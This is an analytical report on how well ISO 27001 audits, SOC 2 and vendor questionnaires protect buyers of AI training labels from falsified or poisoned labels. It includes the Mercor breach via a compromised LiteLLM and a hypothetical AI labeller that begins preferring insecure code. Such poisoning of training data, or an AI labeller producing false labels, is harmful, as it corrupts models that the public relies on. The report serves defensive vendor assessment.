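### The certification audit

The certification body does the first audit in two stages. In the first, its auditors mainly read documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, to see whether the vendor is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff, inspect records and look at systems to see whether the vendor does what the documents describe. In the first and second years, the auditors return for surveillance audits, which usually cover only part of the system. In the third year, they do a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

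Auditors consider the boundary of the ISMS, the risk assessment, and how the vendor's decisions about risk connect to its treatment plan and Statement of Applicability (Watkins, 2024, *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*). Watkins co-edited the rules for certification bodies, which include an annex that suggests evidence for each Annex A control and indicates where auditors might test a system or inspect something visually.

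This approach is good at exposing a vendor that identified a serious risk and did nothing about it, but less good at exposing a risk the vendor never thought of. The checklist, which follows an earlier edition of the rules, covers whether auditors know the security risks of the client's business sector, and an auditor who knew the labelling business might well ask about dishonest annotators. But the 2024 rules no longer set a minimum amount of work experience or training for auditors, according to the international accreditation association IAF. The checklist had required four years in information technology, including at least two in security.

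The 2024 rules could also shorten audits of data vendors. An audit's minimum length depends partly on how many people are in scope, and Watkins notes that it may now be lower where many of them perform identical activities. A vendor with 2,000 annotators seems to fit that description. Shorter audits make less sense for checking label integrity than for checking whether people lock their screens. A few interviews will show what all the annotators were told about locking screens, but a dishonest annotator appears to be doing the same work as the others.

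If the auditors find a serious nonconformity, the vendor must fix it before getting a certificate. For a minor one, a plan to fix it is normally enough. The certificate does not list either kind of nonconformity.

### Accuracy and completeness

ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". The wording is the same in the 2018 edition and in the final draft of the 2026 edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

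This definition covers more than tampering. The annotator who enters a 3 for the login page with unprotected passwords creates an inaccurate record, even if nobody changes it afterwards. The definition also applies to matters of taste, since an annotator who prefers one story but records a preference for the other has reported their own judgement inaccurately. Because it includes completeness, it also covers a manager who deletes every rating that favoured one model. Each remaining label could be honest, but the set as a whole would mislead the buyer.

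ISO 27001 requires a vendor's risk assessment to cover integrity, whereas processing integrity is an optional category in SOC 2. On paper, ISO 27001 therefore gives a buyer of labels a better starting point than a SOC 2 report limited to security.

However, the definition doesn't require anyone to check a label. It specifies what kind of loss to consider, and the vendor works out which events could cause that loss. If the vendor thinks of hackers and failed backups but not of dishonest annotators, it will choose controls against hackers and failed backups. It must act on false labels only if it identifies them as a risk and scores that risk above its limit.

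Popular explanations may encourage the narrower view of integrity. High Table's *What is Integrity*, a glossary entry from an ISO 27001 consultancy, begins with accuracy and completeness but then explains integrity as meaning that nobody has altered, corrupted or destroyed the information without authority. Its examples are a hacker changing financial records, a software bug corrupting a file transfer and an employee deleting a document by accident. If a vendor copied these examples into its risk register, many auditors would accept that it had covered integrity, even though it had not considered anyone who enters false data.

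The definitions in the final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 mention only confidentiality, integrity and availability. They drop a note from the 2018 edition that authenticity and accountability can also be involved. They therefore don't support the view of the certification body DQS that the new edition defines information security more broadly, with more emphasis on authenticity and accountability. DQS does suggest a useful test, which is to ask what evidence would exist if someone disputed where a record came from. It considers many companies weaker on this than on confidentiality. A data vendor that can trace every label to a person can remove all the work of an annotator it catches cheating.

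### The Annex A controls closest to labelling

Control 5.13, "Labelling of information", covers marks such as "confidential" on documents, not training labels. The controls below are more relevant. The middle column lists evidence an auditor would probably accept.

| Control | Likely evidence | Does it concern the content of labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties (5.3) | A list of roles, and system permissions that match it | Only if the vendor treats labelling, review and release as conflicting duties |
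| Supplier controls (5.19 to 5.22) | Supplier risk assessments, contracts with security terms, notes of regular reviews | Possibly, because 5.22 includes monitoring the service a supplier delivers |
| Protection of records (5.33) | Access restrictions, backups, checks for altered files | Possibly, if the vendor treats labels as records |
| Screening (6.1) | Background checks for a sample of annotators | No, it concerns the person |
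| Privileged access (8.2) | A list of administrators, with approvals and periodic reviews | No, it limits who can change labels |
| Logging (8.15) | Sample logs, and proof that the vendor protects and analyses them | Indirectly, if the logs keep each original rating |
| Monitoring (8.16) | Alert rules, review records and records of incidents passed to senior staff | Not usually, because it covers networks, systems and applications |
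| Change management (8.32) | Tickets showing that someone tested and approved each change | No, it covers changes to systems |

The supplier controls are among the most promising. They call for a company to monitor and evaluate both its suppliers' security practices and their "service delivery". For a labelling subcontractor, that could include checking its labels. But as with CC9.2 in SOC 2, a vendor could probably satisfy an auditor with much less, such as the minutes of a quarterly call about late deliveries and security incidents.

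Control 5.33, which covers the protection of records, is the only one in the table that mentions falsification. A vendor might apply it to labels, but companies more often think of records as contracts, accounts and personnel files. Even a vendor that included labels would probably protect them only from changes after entry, since access restrictions and backups do nothing about a rating that was false when it was entered.

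ISO 27001's change management control, 8.32, covers less than its SOC 2 counterpart, CC8.1. It applies to changes to information systems and the facilities that process information but, unlike CC8.1, doesn't mention data, so it doesn't cover an administrator rewriting 300 ratings. The vendor would have to rely on its access controls and logs to prevent or detect this.

Control 8.16, on monitoring, lets a vendor choose whether to look for anomalies in the ratings themselves or only in logins and network traffic, much as CC7.2 does in SOC 2. None of the 93 controls, as worded, plainly requires a company to check whether information was true when somebody entered it.

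### Two vendors with the same certificate

Two hypothetical vendors, Alder and Birch, each employ 400 annotators and sell preference labels to AI developers. Both hold valid ISO 27001 certificates.

Alder's risk register includes the risk that an annotator, alone or with others, enters false ratings. Alder scores the likelihood as 2 and the consequences as 5. The product, 10, is above its limit of 6, so Alder adopts three controls of its own. Annotators from a different team label 10% of items again without seeing the first rating. Managers mix gold questions into the ordinary tasks. Every month, an analyst counts how often reviewers reject each annotator's labels on each topic.

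Birch's risk register lists ways data could leak, including stolen laptops, photographs of screens and annotators who copy clients' prompts. Birch blocks file transfers, enforces clear desks and has everyone sign a confidentiality agreement, but it does not test for false labels. Its auditor should ask why the register contains no risks to integrity, but Birch could answer by adding a line about corrupted backups.

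The two certificates are identical apart from the names and numbers. Each gives the vendor's name and address, the dates, an identification code, the certification body and the edition of the standard. The scope on both is "provision of data annotation services". Each also cites a Statement of Applicability by version number, such as "version 3", without reproducing it.

A buyer could use the scope statement to learn that annotation is inside the ISMS at both companies, and at which sites, but not to choose between the companies.

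Birch's Statement of Applicability includes all 93 Annex A controls. Alder's leaves out 8.30, on outsourced software development, because Alder writes its own software, and adds its three labelling controls at the end. A buyer who only counted the Annex A controls would wrongly prefer Birch. Alder's additions would be noticeable to a buyer looking for controls on the labels themselves, provided Alder had described them clearly. Many companies justify a control with a phrase as short as "risk treatment", which would tell the buyer very little.

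The buyer would have to ask both vendors for the risk register entries that concern delivered labels, and ask Alder for its test results. ISO 27001 doesn't oblige either vendor to share any of this, and some vendors will refuse, saying that a register reveals their weaknesses. A vendor could reasonably offer to show the relevant entries on a call instead.

### The five cases under ISO 27001

ISO 27001 protects best against an outside intruder who alters stored labels (case 1). Annex A has many controls on access, networks, malicious software and backups, and almost any vendor will need most of them. Auditors also know how to test them.

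The vendor's controls on privileged access and logging apply to an administrator who changes labels after review (case 2). As under SOC 2, these controls help only if they cover individual labels and the administrator can't edit the logs. Many systems log only that an administrator opened the database, which would do little to show which ratings had changed.

Protection against one dishonest annotator (case 3) depends almost entirely on the risk register. At Alder, the second labels and the monthly counts could expose a person who falsified ratings on one topic. At Birch, screening and the threat of discipline might discourage the same person, but nobody would check the ratings.

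Collusion by a group or a subcontractor (case 4) is harder still. ISO 27001 has no equivalent of SOC 2's carve-out method, and a vendor must control outside services relevant to its ISMS. But the auditor can examine the vendor's supervision of a subcontractor without visiting the subcontractor. Alder's second labels would help against a group within one team, but much less if the same subcontractor supplied both teams.

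Compromised labelling tools and AI labellers (case 5) fall under the controls on software changes and technology suppliers. ISO 27001 has one advantage here, because it requires a company to repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change. A vendor that replaces half its annotators with a model should therefore reassess its risks before the switch. The vendor again decides whether to consider the model's false labels or only the privacy of the prompts it sends to the model's provider.

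### Whether a risk-based standard can absorb any threat

Defenders of ISO 27001 could object that none of this is a fault in the standard. No list of controls can cover every industry and attack, so ISO leaves companies to identify their own risks. The requirements apply to organisations of any type. Annex A is explicitly not exhaustive, and companies may design whatever controls they need. Alder dealt with false labels without waiting for a new edition, while the AICPA's points of focus on data poisoning are still a draft.

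This is a good defence of what the standard allows, but a much weaker reason to trust a certificate, because Birch also has one.

An auditor who knows to ask about false labels still might not get Birch to add controls against them. Suppose the auditor asks and Birch adds false labels to its risk register. Birch has never found one, so it scores the likelihood as 1. It scores the impact as 2, because if a client discovered some, Birch would have to redo a batch at its own expense. Multiplying the scores gives 2, which is below Birch's limit of 6, so it accepts the risk and adds no new controls. The auditor sees a complete assessment and a risk owner's approval.

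Both scores are doubtful. Birch has never found a false label because it has never looked for one. ISO asks for a "realistic" likelihood, and an auditor could challenge Birch's figure but would have no better data to offer. The consequence score is a harder problem because it may be right from Birch's point of view. ISO defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives, and a company naturally starts with its own objectives. Birch would lose the cost of one batch, while its client could end up with a model that recommends insecure code to millions of people. A vendor can therefore assess its own risk sensibly and still leave the buyer with a risk the buyer would never have accepted.

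Customers can narrow this gap through the contract. A certified vendor must identify what its interested parties require, including contractual obligations, and decide which of those requirements its ISMS will address. Control 5.31 also calls for a record of contractual requirements relevant to information security. If a contract only demands good labels, the vendor can treat that as a quality matter and leave it out of the ISMS. The buyer would do better to describe honest labels as an information security requirement, state how false labels could harm its models, and require the vendor to include that harm when it scores the risk. The certification auditor could then compare the contract with the risk register and question any score that seems too low.

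## What vendor risk questionnaires ask

A vendor risk questionnaire is a list of security questions that a buyer sends to a vendor before signing a contract, and often again every year. The vendor usually answers with "yes", "no" or a short explanation, and no outside auditor has to check the answers. Companies already used these forms in the late 1990s. These forms spread after 2005, when the membership organisation Shared Assessments developed the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025).

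A standard questionnaire saves vendors from answering the same question in hundreds of different wordings. But the people who write these questionnaires mostly have software and cloud suppliers in mind, so the questions are a poor fit for a company that sells human judgements.

### From a blank form to a score

Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) to vet technology suppliers. It is a good example of a vendor risk questionnaire because it is free and its publisher explains the scoring. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* page lists 4.1.6 as the current version. An AI developer would probably send its data vendors a different form, but would follow much the same steps.

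EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* recommends that whoever knows the product best should answer the questionnaire, which may mean passing it between several people. At a data vendor, security staff who fill it in alone can describe the encryption but will have to guess at any question about label checks, because only the labelling managers know how often reviewers reject an annotator's work.

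Many vendors prepare their answers in advance. A completed HECVAT describes a product and isn't specific to one university, so the vendor can send everyone the same file. Defined.ai, a data vendor, has a comparable document for its customers, the *AI Governance Pack* (2026), with prepared answers about consent, the origin of data and the oversight of suppliers.

Buyers also ask for evidence. The University of Memphis asks for a SOC 2 type 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, a recent vulnerability scan and a diagram of how data moves through the system. This list is sensible for a software supplier, but a buyer of labels who used it would learn a lot about the vendor's servers and see none of its labeling work.

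The volunteers who write HECVAT assign each question a "compliant response" and a level of importance. A matching answer raises the vendor's score and any other answer lowers it, as EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains. Many universities treat the total as a grade. They can override the preset answer, change the importance, or mark a question as non-negotiable, which puts it on a separate sheet of high-risk items. SIG templates don't include correct answers, and ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* tells buyers to decide which answers are right.

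A total score can hide the one answer that matters to a buyer of labels. Suppose a buyer has 600 points' worth of security questions and adds a 10-point question about whether anyone rechecks labels. A vendor that answers "no" to that question and gets everything else right scores 600 out of 610, or 98%.

Reviewers also need to read vendors' explanations, because a formula that counts only "Yes" answers would miss any contradiction in the explanation. In its *HECVAT Solution Provider Response* (2025) for SIMnet, a homework product, McGraw Hill answered "Yes" when asked if it had run without unplanned disruptions for 12 months, but added that an incident had triggered its incident management process. The incident may not have interrupted the service, or the right answer may have been "No".

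If an answer is unclear, the buyer sends the form back with notes. Michael Menne wrote on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list (*HECVAT*, 2021) that most vendors "take a few attempts to get the answers we are looking for". Over several rounds, vendors may give fuller answers, but they may also learn what the buyer wants to read.

EDUCAUSE advises vendors to update their answers at least once a year. It used to support a shared index of completed forms, but many of the forms went out of date, and the index closed in July 2025. A labelling workforce can change much faster than a data centre. A vendor that updates its form each January and hires a new subcontractor in March might not disclose the subcontractor for ten months.

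### When a certificate replaces the answers

EDUCAUSE says most colleges accept a recent SOC 2 type 2 report as an authoritative review, and many will consider another standard questionnaire. The University of Memphis doesn't require its own questionnaire from a vendor with a current HECVAT. For something like encryption, accepting a SOC 2 report in place of questionnaire answers makes sense, because an auditor's test is better evidence than the vendor's word.

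A SOC 2 report limited to security may contain no test of labelling, so a buyer who accepts the report in place of questionnaire answers loses the chance to ask about it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to check a provider's report for gaps that matter to their own use, but someone in procurement who has never thought about false labels is unlikely to notice that labelling tests are missing.

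### The standard question sets

The SIG is the longest of the well-known sets. According to the website State of AI, it has 1,936 questions in its most detailed version, 627 in the core version and 128 in the short one. The 2026 edition, which Shared Assessments scheduled for release in September 2025, refers to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. In March 2026, Shared Assessments (2026) began moving the SIG from a spreadsheet to an online service with the same content.

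Mitratech, a software company that licenses the SIG, reports in *SIG 2026* that the 2026 edition adds no new risk domains but makes AI governance a standard requirement. AI governance usually means policies, named responsibilities and risk assessments for the AI a company builds or uses. A data vendor could have all of these without ever rechecking a label. A buyer with a licence should search the 1,936 questions for "annotator", "label" and "poisoning" before assuming that any of them covers false labels.

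The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud providers. In June 2026 it released the current AI version, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, which follows the Alliance's own list of AI controls. Vendors assess themselves against each control and justify their answers with evidence. The questionnaire sorts controls by stage of the AI lifecycle and by type of asset, such as data or models, which should help buyers find the ones about data. But a vendor that had never audited a label could still truthfully answer yes to the Alliance's sample question, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and give meeting minutes as evidence.

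HECVAT has 321 questions, including 69 on privacy, 32 on AI and 19 on accessibility for disabled users, according to *HECVAT 4.0*, a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the form. UpGuard (2026), which also sells vendor-risk software, paraphrases the whole form in a checklist, where most of the remaining 200 or so questions cover passwords, encryption, backups, firewalls and disaster recovery. The AI questions deal largely with policies, prompts and plugins, and only a handful of questions concern training data.

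| Subject of the HECVAT question | What a "yes" would tell a buyer of labels |
|---|---|
| Keeping training data apart from live customer data | Nothing about whether the labels are true |
| Checking training data before use | Somebody checks something |
| Limiting access to training data to people who need it | Unrelated staff can't easily change labels |
| Monitoring and auditing training data over time | Later changes might come to light |
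| Watermarking training data | The owner might be able to prove theft |
| Adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile examples so that it resists them | The vendor has tried to harden its own model |

The question about checking training data, numbered AIML-03, comes closest to label integrity. HECVAT Pro's *ML Training Data Quality Control*, a commercial explanation of the form, compares such checks to quality control in a factory and says they include "verifying that the data actually represents what you think it does". The explanation lists the question as critical, with a weight of 10 out of 10 in the vendor's score. However, HECVAT Pro's *Watermarking ML Training Data* gives the same weight to a question about invisible markers that help a company prove someone stole its data.

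A data vendor might never reach either question. Vendors complete the AI worksheet only if they report that their product has AI features or that they plan to add some within a year. McGraw Hill answered no, and its form then displayed an instruction to skip the worksheet. A company that sells purely human labels could also truthfully answer no and skip every question about training data, even if all its customers are AI developers. A vendor with its own labelling model would have to complete the worksheet, but might answer only about the data used to train that model.

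Some question sets mention data poisoning. SaltyCloud lists it among HECVAT's machine-learning topics. P-SSCRM, a public framework for managing software supply chain risks, includes it in the definition of a control called *Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, but none of the control's three questions mentions it. Two are about how a company evaluates and monitors AI models. The third is "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?" This is one of the better questions in any of these sets because a company can't answer it with just "yes".

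The questionnaires barely cover the people who produce labels. UpGuard's checklist includes security set-up for new staff and prompt removal of access when they leave, but nothing on who labels data, how the vendor pays them or who checks their work. HECVAT includes a question about all "employee work locations", but a vendor with 50 employees in California and 8,000 freelance annotators in other countries could reasonably answer "United States", because the freelancers are not employees.

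### What a truthful yes leaves open

"Do you have a quality assurance process for data?" is a typical question, and nearly every data vendor can say yes. At one vendor, a program rejects blank fields and ratings outside the permitted range. At another, a second annotator rates a tenth of the items without seeing the first rating, and managers investigate anyone whose work often fails. The question doesn't cover how many labels the vendor checks, who checks them, what counts as an error, what happens to an annotator who makes too many, or whether the process could catch deliberate falsification as well as carelessness.

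A second common question is whether the vendor limits access to training data to people who need it. Limiting access helps protect confidentiality and reduces the number of people who could tamper with stored labels. But annotators and reviewers need access to do their work, so the limit doesn't exclude an annotator who knowingly prefers the login page with unprotected passwords, or the reviewer who lets that rating through. A vendor could cut the number of people with access from 900 to 300 and still include the dishonest annotator.

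The third question comes from Defined.ai's pack: "Are data transformations, labeling steps and augmentations traceable?" The company answers yes and says its suppliers must disclose each step in a questionnaire, including their labelling procedures and layers of quality review. Elsewhere, it describes a list that links each item in a dataset to its source and to the consent of the person concerned.

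With records like these, a buyer of street photographs could find out where a picture came from and whether the people in it had consented. If the picture carried the false label "no pedestrian", the buyer would want to know who entered it, who reviewed it and what else that annotator had labelled. A description of the labelling procedure doesn't include that information. Defined.ai may well keep such records, but a buyer can't tell from its answer.

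The pack also shows that a vendor's answers to one questionnaire can depend on its suppliers' answers to another. When asked whether it audits outside data providers for ethical compliance, Defined.ai again answers yes. The review includes an "Ethical Questionnaire" and an onboarding process that covers the law, consent, security and data practices, backed by a code of conduct and a contract. The buyer is therefore relying in part on the supplier's description of itself, passed on by the vendor, although "audited" may suggest an on-site inspection.

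### Whether the answers predict security

Many practitioners criticize questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance article calls them ineffective, though it grants that they were once the best option available. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns hospitals that vendors' data governance and the integrity of their models are hard to verify, and that vendors don't report AI risks such as leaked training data. The guide carries some weight because people from hospitals, insurers and device makers contributed to it, but one of its two leaders comes from Censinet, which sells vendor assessment software. Neither document measures how often vendors' answers are wrong.

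A proper test would involve recording several hundred vendors' answers and counting their security incidents over the next few years. Insurers are well placed to run one because applicants for cyber insurance describe their controls on a form, and insurers later see which companies make claims. If companies that reported multi-factor authentication made fewer claims, that would be good evidence for asking about it. It wouldn't show that the answers were accurate, though, since a careful company might both fill in forms well and avoid break-ins for other reasons.

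Even a strong result from a study based on insurance claims would give a buyer little evidence about false labels. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked and file a claim. A false preference rating may never be noticed, and a buyer who does notice one is likely to treat it as poor quality. A vendor with thousands of undetected false labels would therefore count as a success in such a study.

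Broad questions also do little to help a buyer identify vendors with good checks, because vendors with weak checks can truthfully give the same answers. Suppose 20 of 100 data vendors have checks that would catch a dishonest annotator. All 20 say yes to "Do you have a quality assurance process?", and so do 70 of the other 80, because they check for blank fields or read a few samples. Of the 90 vendors that say yes, 20 have good checks, so a yes raises the chance that a vendor has them from 20% to only 22%.

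Now the buyer asks for last quarter's rate of disagreement between annotators who couldn't see each other's ratings. If all 20 good vendors but only five of the others can supply it, a vendor that does has an 80% chance of being good. The effect is real even though nobody in the example lied, but the numbers are invented.

### The five cases under questionnaires

Questionnaires cover outside intruders who alter stored labels better than they cover any other threat. HECVAT's questions on passwords, encryption, network monitoring and penetration tests all apply here, and a vendor with poor defences would have to admit it or lie in writing. UpGuard's checklist includes two controls relevant to an administrator who changes labels after review: barriers that stop one person from holding several critical administrative roles, and logs that are protected from tampering. The buyer would still have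 to ask whether those logs cover individual ratings.

An annotator could enter false labels and still satisfy nearly everything in the standard questionnaires without being caught. McGraw Hill's form, for instance, states that all staff pass background checks and take yearly data protection training, but neither involves looking at anyone's ratings. Question AIML-03 might prompt a vendor to describe a useful check, provided the vendor reached the AI worksheet and understood the question to be about its product.

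The standard questions about subcontractors are worse, because they rank these companies without regard to how many labels each one produces. UpGuard's checklist calls for a list of outside companies with access to the customer's data, sorted into high, medium and low risk by how sensitive that data is. A subcontractor that labels public photographs or harmless chatbot answers sees nothing sensitive, so it falls in the low-risk group and gets the lightest review. Yet it might produce every label in the delivery, in which case its annotators could corrupt the buyer's whole dataset by colluding.

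The newer AI questions do help with compromised labelling tools and AI labellers. HECVAT covers how a vendor vets outside AI providers. The vendor-risk company ProcessUnity added eight AI controls to its question set in March 2026, including a log of all model versions that documents every change. If an AI labeller suddenly began to prefer insecure code, such a log would help the vendor work out which version was responsible and which labels to withdraw, but only after somebody noticed the change in the labels.

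### A question the buyer can add tomorrow

Buyers control what questionnaires ask, which gives questionnaires a large advantage over SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A buyer worried about colluding annotators can write a question and send it the next day, whereas the AICPA's proposed points of focus on data poisoning may not appear in reports until 2029. Buyers can also build on existing forms. EDUCAUSE lets universities modify HECVAT, and a company can attach its own page to the standard form it already uses.

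Some buyers also ask vendors for more than a "yes". Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026), which the university's data ethics committee uses to review proposed AI projects, includes with every question one example answer that is too vague and one that is specific enough to evaluate. The same format would work for questions about labels. The vague example could be "We have rigorous multi-layer quality assurance", and the specific one could give the share of labels rechecked and the number rejected.

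More detailed answers take longer to read, and some buyers are turning to AI for help. An August webinar by EDUCAUSE (2026) covered using AI to summarise HECVAT answers, point out gaps and draft follow-up questions, along with doubts about its reliability. A model could probably spot that a vendor had described its procedures without giving any results, but it couldn't tell from the form whether any results given were true.

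Even when the questions are good, the vendor is reporting on itself. It wants to win the contract, so its sales team may give the most favourable answer that isn't false. An honest vendor can also be wrong. Its head office may report that annotators never use chatbots, because the rules forbid it and nobody has caught an annotator doing it, while a subcontractor's staff paste in chatbot answers every day.

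## What has happened at vetted suppliers, and how far the reports can be trusted

An outside audit is supposed to save buyers from relying on a vendor's account of itself, but it can still fail a buyer of labels in two ways. The report may be untrue because the auditor tested little or nothing, or it may be true but cover something other than labels. A theft from the data vendor Mercor in March 2026 drew attention to the first problem, because it happened just as a firm that helped companies get SOC 2 reports faced accusations of faking them. The second problem got much less attention, though it may matter more to label buyers.

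### The theft from Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models from many companies.

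The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. On March 19, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM used Trivy in the automated process that built its releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's account of the attack, lists the weaknesses that probably let the attackers go further. LiteLLM had not restricted its build to a specific version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one. It also ran every step of the process in one shared environment and kept the credentials for publishing new releases there, where the malicious Trivy could read them.

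On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The malware searched each computer for passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud accounts, and sent them to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. According to an NHS Digital alert, they were uploaded at 10:39 and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours later. People and automated systems download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month. At that rate, there would have been almost 90,000 downloads even in 40 minutes, although many would have been of older versions.

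Mercor was among the companies that installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data. The letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool. Mercor may have confused it with Trivy.

It is less clear how much the intruder took. Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, said it had up to four terabytes. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* says the gang claimed to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of files that included video interviews and identity documents. The gang published samples, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. In June, Mercor (2026) said on its website that the theft had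 affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The headline of Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* puts the number of people exposed at 40,000. That would be less than 1% of the experts, so both the headline and Mercor's statement could be accurate.

Mercor also said the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. In its June statement, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach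 exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended the relationship. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

By late April, people whose data Mercor held had filed at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared background checks with its partners and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor disputes these claims. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm acting for some of the plaintiffs, describes a complaint about recorded interviews and facial biometric data. These suits concern privacy and the treatment of workers, not the quality of labels.

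### Whether anyone changed the labels

Neither Mercor's two June statements nor the early news reports by Nolan and by Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, mention altered labels. This is only weak evidence that nobody altered any. Mercor describes working out whose personal information the intruder downloaded, but it doesn't mention comparing stored ratings with logs or older copies, which investigators would have had to do to find altered labels.

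Still, most likely nobody changed the labels. A gang like Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish what it has stolen and would gain nothing from quietly changing ratings.

An intruder with different aims could have used the same access to corrupt labels. The malware collected database passwords, which often let the holder change records as well as read them. An intruder who could read project files would also learn which models the labels were for and what reviewers checked. If Lapsus$ really has identity documents and interview videos, a buyer of that data could try to get hired as a labeler by posing as a qualified doctor or programmer. False labels entered months later would then appear to come from an ordinary annotator with a valid account.

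When experts work on the customer's platform, the labels are stored outside Mercor's own database. This protects the labels from an intruder who gets into that database, but not from an impostor whom Mercor has hired. Mercor says that since the theft it has checked the outside software it uses and tightened its cloud settings. It says it now also changes its access keys regularly, pays for penetration tests and has its systems monitored around the clock. These are sensible measures against another theft, but none of them involves examining labels.

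There is better evidence of bad labels at Scale AI, where they came from annotators with valid accounts. *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (Sam Blum, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a project on which many annotators submitted what the company called spam, including gibberish and text copied from chatbots. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The annotators apparently wanted quick pay, so these were not false labels in the strict sense, but they show how much bad work can enter a vendor's systems without a break-in. An auditor could have tested Scale AI's passwords and encryption that month and truthfully reported that they worked.

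### What Mercor could show its customers

It is hard to establish which certificates Mercor held in March. The best evidence is Mercor's undated job advertisement for a *Security GRC Lead* to run governance, risk and compliance. It describes continuous monitoring for a SOC 2 type 2 report and an ISO 27001 programme that Mercor is "standing up now". Mercor probably wrote the advertisement after the theft, because it says the company pays experts more than $4 million a day, twice the figure that TechRepublic gave in April. If so, Mercor most likely had no ISO 27001 certificate when the intruder got in. The advertisement does not specify when Mercor first received a SOC 2 report or which categories the report covers.

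The advertisement calls Mercor's compliance record a "sales gate" for every contract worth more than $50 million. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the customers whose audits the new employee will handle, and mentions a quarterly customer audit of the kind KPMG performs. So the largest AI developers do more than collect standard documents. Their auditors could ask to see how Mercor checks labels, although the advertisement describes the work only as security and compliance.

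Mercor also wants to answer every questionnaire within 48 hours, using a searchable bank of earlier answers and AI-written drafts. A stored answer about how often reviewers reject labels is likely to be out of date.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve sold software that automates much of the preparation for SOC 2 audits and similar reviews. Two MIT students left university in 2023 to build it. According to MIT's newspaper, The Tech (2026), the company reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In March 2026, a former client writing on Substack as DeepDelver accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports.

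According to Inc., the main accusations are that Delve produced identical audit reports, invented evidence of security controls and sent clients to unaccredited firms overseas. *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, an online discussion, quotes a longer summary alleging that the auditors' conclusions were written before clients had described their companies, and that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text.

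The figure of 493 doesn't prove much. It counts the reports that shared some text, which doesn't mean that the reports were 99.8% alike. Auditors use standard wording for their opinions, so two honest reports can have whole paragraphs in common. Delve similarly attributed the likeness to industry templates. But templates can't explain a conclusion that an auditor reached before seeing any evidence, and if that accusation is true, the reports were worthless regardless of their wording.

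Delve replied to the Substack post on March 20, saying that it did not conduct audits and that independent, licensed auditors issued all final reports, according to TechInformed. Clients could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. This establishes who was responsible for the opinions, but not whether those auditors tested anything. On March 24, Delve offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests.

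Several clients said they were moving to competitors, and Y Combinator dropped Delve. The accusations were still unproven when The Tech reported them in April, and Delve has denied them.

The evidence suggests that LiteLLM relied on Delve, and that Mercor was connected to Delve through LiteLLM. Some accounts link Delve to the Mercor theft too directly. Captain Compliance's headline blames Mercor's trust in a "fraudulent compliance startup", but the article describes Delve as the source of LiteLLM's certifications. DigitalToday, relaying a TechCrunch report of March 30, says LiteLLM hired Delve to obtain two certifications. One suit listed by ComplianceHub names Mercor, Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, as defendants, and the complaint refers to Delve's work for BerriAI. Mercor's job advertisement mentions a different compliance platform, Vanta.

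LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and offered the reports to customers on its enterprise plan. A company that just installed the free library might never have asked for them, because programmers can add open-source software in seconds without going through the procurement staff who would normally collect a SOC 2 report.

A more thorough audit also probably would not have prevented the March attack. The attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process, so an auditor who sampled the official releases and checked that each was approved could have found every approval in order. A good auditor might well have objected, though, to storing the publishing credentials in a shared environment.

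### A new audit and a second compromise

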